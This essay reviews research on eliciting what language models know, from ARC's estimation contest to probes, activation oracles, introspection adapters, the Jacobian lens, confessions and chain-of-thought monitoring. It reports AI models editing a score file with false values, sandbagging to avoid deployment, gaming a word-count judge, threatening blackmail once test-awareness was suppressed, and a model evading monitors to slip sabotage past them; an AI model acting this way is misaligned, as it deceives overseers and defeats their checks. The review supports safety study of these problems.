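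Another gap is how to handle real data. Studying a network's weights can't show how often people ask for help with homework, so somebody has to measure it. Winer considers this safe because nature hasn't adapted to fool people, as a trained model might have. ARC would learn about the inputs from samples and then calculate what the model does with them, but it has spent very little time on the details.

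### A public contest

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes. ARC concedes in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its own methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants receive the weights of random networks and have to estimate the networks' average outputs within a fixed compute budget. They may use any method, including sampling.

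The networks in the first phase were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget was enough to run about 65,000 random inputs through each. Improved forms of sampling did very well. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* began with an analytic method and ended with a sampler that scored 23 times better. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) ran every network on the same set of carefully spaced inputs and scored 4.2 times better than the plain sampling reference.

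Calculation was still useful when combined with sampling. The entry in *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers* used cumulant propagation to correct a sampling estimate. In the second phase, *Complementary errors beat either branch* reports that mixing a simpler analytic estimate with a sampling estimate reduced the error score by about 25%, because their errors were largely unrelated.

These results are provisional and come only from participants who chose to publish. *A technique census of Phase 1* mentions a participant who looked through 1,405 graded entries and found 864 better than their own, nearly all undocumented. The final ranking depends on the second phase, which accepts entries until 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks in that phase are 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, which should suit cumulant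 propagation better.

The first phase doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that a good enough method exists. But the principle is meant to cover networks with far more than 32 layers, and the published entries give little sign that pure calculation can yet compete with sampling even at that depth.

The contest is also a small experiment in automating alignment research. ARC encouraged entrants to use language models because it had turned part of a theoretical problem into a score that agents can try to raise. *A calibrated account of the sampling plateau, plus two negative results* discloses that agents largely wrote and ran the experiments, while people directed the strategy and checked the results. ARC warned that entrants could cheat the program that counts operations, so this score also needs protection against cheating.

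### The odds, and what is left of the original question

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to ARC's other main assumption, that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He expects the next few years of work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover slightly, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Matolcsi puts the chance of success at roughly zero, though he thinks the attempt might produce useful techniques.

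Even if ARC's present work succeeded, it would not directly answer the 2021 question of how to get a model to report what it knows. ARC's methods estimate how often something happens, and somebody first has to define that thing mathematically. It might be possible to define a program deleting its own logs, but it is much harder to define a safety assessment overlooking an important possibility. Winer says the most neglected part of ARC's work is the problem of specifying what to align a model to.

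Mechanistic anomaly detection was meant to avoid the need for such a definition by comparing reasons rather than outcomes. Winer writes that work on it is mostly on hold, that he can't begin to explain how it would work, and that nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture with serious evidence behind it. Others haven't given up. awestover's *MAD Agenda* proposes concrete conjectures that would count as progress if proved or refuted. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* found that detectors based on a model's internal features worked well on some tasks.

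ARC's current work also barely addresses the mismatch between a machine's concepts and human ones. A reviewer with an accurate account of every calculation in an automated researcher's network might still be unable to tell which of them amount to knowing that an experiment was flawed.

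## How well can present methods find out what a model knows?

Most researchers who try to read a model's knowledge plant a secret in a model, or choose a question with a known answer, and count how often a method finds it, rather than asking for the kind of guarantee that ARC wanted. On these tests, the methods have improved a good deal since 2022, and some of the best are surprisingly simple.

### The first probes

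As a network processes a sentence, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers to read off some fact, such as whether the sentence is true. Training a probe normally requires labelled examples, so it can reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

In December 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do without labels, called contrast-consistent search. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". Exactly one of them is true, so if a probe p gives the probability that a statement is true, its two answers should add up to 1. Training reduces the average of

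[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes answers of 0.5 to everything. Answers of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while two answers of 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly.

Properties other than truth can also fit this pattern. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that a probe could score perfectly while tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, the probe often learned to track Alice's opinion. A safety researcher using such a probe might get the opinion of whoever was most prominent in the text.

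Alex Mallen and colleagues again trained probes on labeled examples, but only easy ones. They first trained "quirky" models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. They then trained probes on the Alice prompts and tested them on the Bob prompts. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in accuracy between the two contexts, as measured by a standard ranking metric, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. But the models still had to answer correctly for Alice, so their training favored keeping the right answers available.

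Redwood Research built four datasets that more closely resemble the problem of the diamond and the camera. Each example has several measurements of whether something happened, and in some examples tampering makes all of them positive. The detectors Redwood tried beat simple baselines on most datasets but were far from perfect.

### Models trained to keep a secret

More recent experiments use models that deny what they know. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another answers questions as though the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. The third follows an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but won't reveal the instruction.

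A smaller language model then served as the auditor. It usually received one exchange with the secretive model and the output of one elicitation method, and had to guess the secret. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for.

The most effective methods only changed the text given to the model. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish the sentence. In a variation, the auditor has the model write the user's next message, because its secrecy training mainly covered what it writes as the assistant. With these methods, the auditor identified the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time.

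Methods that read the model's internals also helped, but less. One was the logit lens, which treats activations from the middle of the network as if they were the final ones and lists the words the model would then output. Another was the sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into features that people can describe. Both struggled when the auditor asked for the secret outright, because a model can refuse without retrieving the secret, and then the activations may not contain it. A developer who wants to know whether an agent noticed a flaw in its experiment would therefore do better to read the activations from while the agent was running the experiment.

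Nearly every method failed on direct questions about the secret word. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and the success rate rose noticeably when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

Cywiński and colleagues also corrected a mistake of their own that probably matters to other studies. In an earlier draft, they had trained two of the models without mixing in ordinary conversation, which biased the models' activations towards the secret and made the internal methods look unrealistically good. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat data. Most planted secrets come from similarly short, narrow training, while what a model learns over months of broad training may be much more spread out. Cywiński and colleagues also concede that a person or a capable model might have uncovered these secrets in an ordinary long conversation.

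### Asking one model about another's activations

The logit lens gives an auditor a list of words to interpret. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fed the activations in by putting placeholder words in the oracle's prompt and changing the oracle's own activations at those positions:

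h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's original activation at the placeholder, v is the activation from the other model, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The formula scales v to the length of h, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers.

They trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. It had to answer questions about another model's instructions, classify statements as true or false, and work out which words came just before or after the activations. None of the training activations came from a model with a secret. They then tested the oracle on the secretive models from the previous study. It identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that read internals, and the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4%. The oracle needed only a single question, while the earlier methods needed a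 separately tuned procedure for each kind of secret.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports much less encouraging test results. Its researchers worried that an oracle might only be reconstructing the nearby text, since most of its training had taught it to do that. They wrote 25 problems in two versions, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. They then picked 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's attempts at both versions, even though its situation was different in each. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and when nothing was missing, it reported that something was missing 59% of the time.

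They also tried the oracle on Chinese models that know about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre but refuse to discuss it or lie about it. The oracle described the hidden information, but it was a retrained copy of the same model, so it already had that information. An ordinary copy given only the text did about as well, and the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. A correct answer is poor evidence that an oracle has read the activations if it could have answered from its own knowledge.

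The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. When researchers pushed a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version, calls the results "a meaningful negative update" on present oracles as general safety tools, but describes the limitations as fixable.

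### Training a model to describe its own habits

A model might be better than an outside reader at describing what is inside it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to report habits they had learned:

1. They made hundreds of versions of one model and gave nearly all of them an odd habit, such as adding mistakes when someone asks for help with spelling.
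2. They trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make whichever version it was attached to describe its own habit.
3. They attached the adapter to new versions with habits it had never seen.

Their main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting a country's interests, that they had been trained not to confess. An auditing agent with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that read the models' internals. The agent could make ten guesses, and one correct guess was enough.

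The adapter was better at finding habits than the reason for them. One test model had 52 related habits, all of which came from a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the reward model that scored it. The model reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. It never mentioned the aim, which would remain if a developer fixed only those 16 habits.

False alarms are a serious limitation. The adapter tends to invent habits like the ones in its training when the model has none of them. In a test on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation, two sandbagging models reported something of the kind in 33.0% of their responses. Similar models that didn't sandbag did so in 15.8%. If 5% of models sandbagged and one of them gave such a report, the chance that it was really sandbagging would be

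(0.05 × 0.33) / (0.05 × 0.33 + 0.95 × 0.158) ≈ 10%

That is only twice the original 5%. But in the auditing exercise where the two sandbagging models first appeared, ten other methods failed to detect them reliably, so even a weak signal is some progress.

The method also works best on habits that a model picked up after the adapter's starting version was made. When researchers added two AuditBench behaviours after that point, the models reported them 22% and 26% of the time. When the starting version already had the behaviours, the rates were only 8% and 10%. This matters for automated research because an agent's tendency to oversell its results presumably comes from its main training, so a developer may have no earlier version without it.

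Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly draws out self-knowledge that a model already has, because very small adapters work fairly well. Larger models also benefited more. On habits similar to those in training, accuracy with an adapter was 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion weights and 77.3% for one with 14 billion, while models without an adapter stayed below 10% at every size.

### Words that a model is ready to say

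In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that reads a model's activations without training another model to interpret them. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change in the activations would affect what the model says now or later. For each layer ℓ, researchers calculate the average effect over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

In this formula, h_ℓ,t is the activations in layer ℓ at word position t, and h_final,t′ is the activations in the last layer at the same or a later position. Researchers multiply a layer's activations by J_ℓ and convert the result into a ranked list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper, explains that the averaging picks out concepts the model could talk about in many contexts, including concepts it isn't about to mention.

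For example, researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens listed "spider" partway through the network, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. This swap is stronger evidence than an ordinary probe provides, because it shows that the model was using the information.

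Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also applies the lens to misbehaviour. In a scenario from its pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. While it typed the false values, the lens listed "manipulation". In another scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It didn't attempt blackmail, but the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its good behaviour in the original test may therefore have depended partly on knowing that it was a test, which a safety assessment needs to find out.

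The lens shows only part of what a model knows. The basic version lists single tokens (roughly, words), so it can miss ideas that take a phrase to express or have no human name. The patterns it finds account for less than a tenth of the activity in the network. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude said the language was French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Some part of the network that the lens couldn't show was still using the correct information.

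A list of words also needs interpreting. "Manipulation" might appear because a model is falsifying data or because it suspects that someone else has. A developer who can check the score file can tell which, but this is harder when the word is the only evidence.

### Do models have beliefs to report?

All these methods assume that there is something inside a model worth calling knowledge. "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" (2023), by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, examined contrast-consistent search and a probe trained on labelled statements. Both generalised badly in very basic ways. For instance, a probe trained to recognise true statements could fail on statements containing the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann argued that even a probe that passed such tests might have found some other property that true statements usually have, such as being widely repeated.

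Some critics go further and claim that a language model can't have beliefs because its training rewards it only for predicting words. Levinstein and Herrmann reject this argument because keeping track of what is true can be a good way to predict words. Similarly, evolution favours animals that leave offspring, and knowing where food is helps them do so. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models have beliefs is a question for experiments.

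The following year they proposed four conditions for a representation inside a model to count as a belief. It should be accurate and coherent, work the same way across different subjects, and affect what the model does. The J-lens experiments provide some evidence on the last condition. When researchers swapped "France" for "China", Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency changed to match. But a model can have China in mind without believing a particular claim about it. An assessor would want to know whether the model represents "this experiment is flawed" as true, and whether that affects what it does next. The model may have no settled view for any method to extract.

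### Getting answers without labels

Another approach is to train a model to give better answers by using what it already knows. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, introduced an algorithm that looks for a set of answers that fit together. It labels a few examples at random, then keeps adding and changing labels to raise this score:

score = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

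The sum is high when the model assigns high probability to each label yᵢ given the question xᵢ and the other labels, and α sets the weight on this sum. On tasks covering common misconceptions, school mathematics and judging which chatbot answers are helpful, training on the resulting labels worked about as well as training on human labels.

The more interesting test used a task that people do badly, guessing a blogger's gender from a post. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that five annotators got 60% of the test examples right. The model could do much better, but examples labelled by the annotators didn't bring out its full ability. People would face a similar problem in supervising a system that knows more than they do.

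The paper also reports a test designed to fail, in which researchers asked a model which of two poems was better but secretly defined "better" as mentioning the sun. The algorithm couldn't recover this definition, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favours mentioning the sun. The algorithm can elicit only concepts that are already prominent in the model and, like contrast-consistent search, it has difficulty when the truth isn't the most prominent one.

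In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) thought earlier tests had been too easy in three ways. No other feature of the data was more prominent than truth, the training examples were balanced between right and wrong answers, and every question had an answer the model could give. They built datasets without these advantages, and no method did reliably well on any of the three problems. Training several models and combining their answers helped only sometimes, as did mixing in labelled easy examples.

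Alignment research would probably have all three problems. A model might represent a well-known laboratory's opinion of a new technique more prominently than the truth about it. A batch of results might contain only a few bad ones. And some questions, such as whether a strange new system is "really" scheming, may not have a clear answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 made mistakes on an exercise from an Ancient Greek textbook but corrected them when someone who knew Greek asked the right follow-up questions. A small public challenge invited people to get the right answers from the model without knowing any Greek. According to *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, nobody managed this with Opus 4.6, and the only thing that worked was to use the newer Claude Opus 4.7, which got the exercise right on its first attempt.

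### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from good work. After a model finishes a task, it writes a confession that lists what it was supposed to do and says whether it did it. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and a model that admits to cheating keeps whatever reward it got for the task.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, expect honesty to be the easiest way to get this reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer. It will learn to cheat. After cheating, it can easily confess and point to the line of code that proves it. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, and a false one only half the time, honesty earns more reward on average.

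One test of this used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with particular numbers of words, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%, presumably because the judge could check a sentence once the model had pointed it out.

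A critic in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* accepts that this is likely to be true today but doubts that it will last. The worrying case is a model that can predict which false statements the judge will believe. Suppose a model knows that its safety assessment relies on a bad assumption, but the argument is too difficult for the judge to follow. An honest confession might convince the judge 40% of the time and "I found no serious problems" 95% of the time, so the reward would favour the lie.

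Confessions also depend on what the model is aware of. Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess properly when they had failed out of confusion than when they had misbehaved on purpose. In one test, models admitted giving wrong answers but often left out their reason, which was to stay below a score that would have prevented their deployment. The introspection adapter similarly showed researchers what the model had done but not why.

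### Reading a model's written reasoning

Current models usually write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is the most convenient evidence about what a model knows, because anyone with access can read it, but it may leave out things that affect the answer. The chain of thought can also mislead, as when Claude Mythos 5 described real computers as simulated and Anthropic's monitor accepted the description.

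A model's written reasoning may be becoming weaker evidence of what it knows. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes the system card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and it suspects that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

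These findings come mostly from tests in which people told Astra to evade the monitors, so they show its ability to do so rather than its normal behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of that drop might be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

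The design of the network may also matter. OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses looped Transformers, in which activations pass through the same layers several times before the model writes a word, so more of the reasoning can happen without text. Several safety experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, has urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

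Developers already rely on such evidence before they release a model. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff could use it, and OpenAI monitors the model's full records of work, including its written reasoning. Anthropic uses auditing agents and also examines models' internals. Before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test and checked whether its behaviour got worse. OpenAI says its results on Astra make it more important to develop audits that don't depend on a model's written reasoning. Confessions are one candidate, since they can work even when a model writes no reasoning, but in January OpenAI's researchers still described larger-scale tests of them as future work.

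### Secrets that somebody already knew

To score any of these methods, researchers need to know the right answer, and they usually get it by planting it or by asking something they can check:

| Method | What it had to find | How researchers knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill attacks, logit lens | A secret word, gender or instruction | They trained it in or put it in the prompt |
| Activation oracles | The same secrets | The same way |
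| Introspection adapters | Hidden habits | They or others trained them in |
| Unsupervised elicitation | Answers to maths and other questions | The datasets included them |
| Confessions | Sentences of the wrong length | They could count the words |

Researchers also use the known answers to tune the methods. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for the oracle in each test and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. Cywiński and colleagues used practice examples to choose how to begin the model's reply. A developer looking for an unknown secret would have no such examples, so they might pick a question that doesn't work and conclude that there was nothing to find.

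A person could also state any of these planted secrets in a sentence, so a method could find every secret word and hidden habit and still fail on knowledge that doesn't fit human concepts. An oracle can also learn a shortcut, much as a reporter can learn to simulate people. If it can usually answer correctly by inferring the answer from nearby text, training does little to teach it to read anything deeper.

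The blogging experiment goes furthest towards avoiding the problem, because the annotators really couldn't judge the answers, which the researchers had from another source. Researchers could do something similar with alignment experiments. They would ask a model whether a result will replicate, record what each method reads from the model, and then repeat the experiment. This would test the methods on knowledge that nobody had at the time, but only for questions that somebody can later settle safely.
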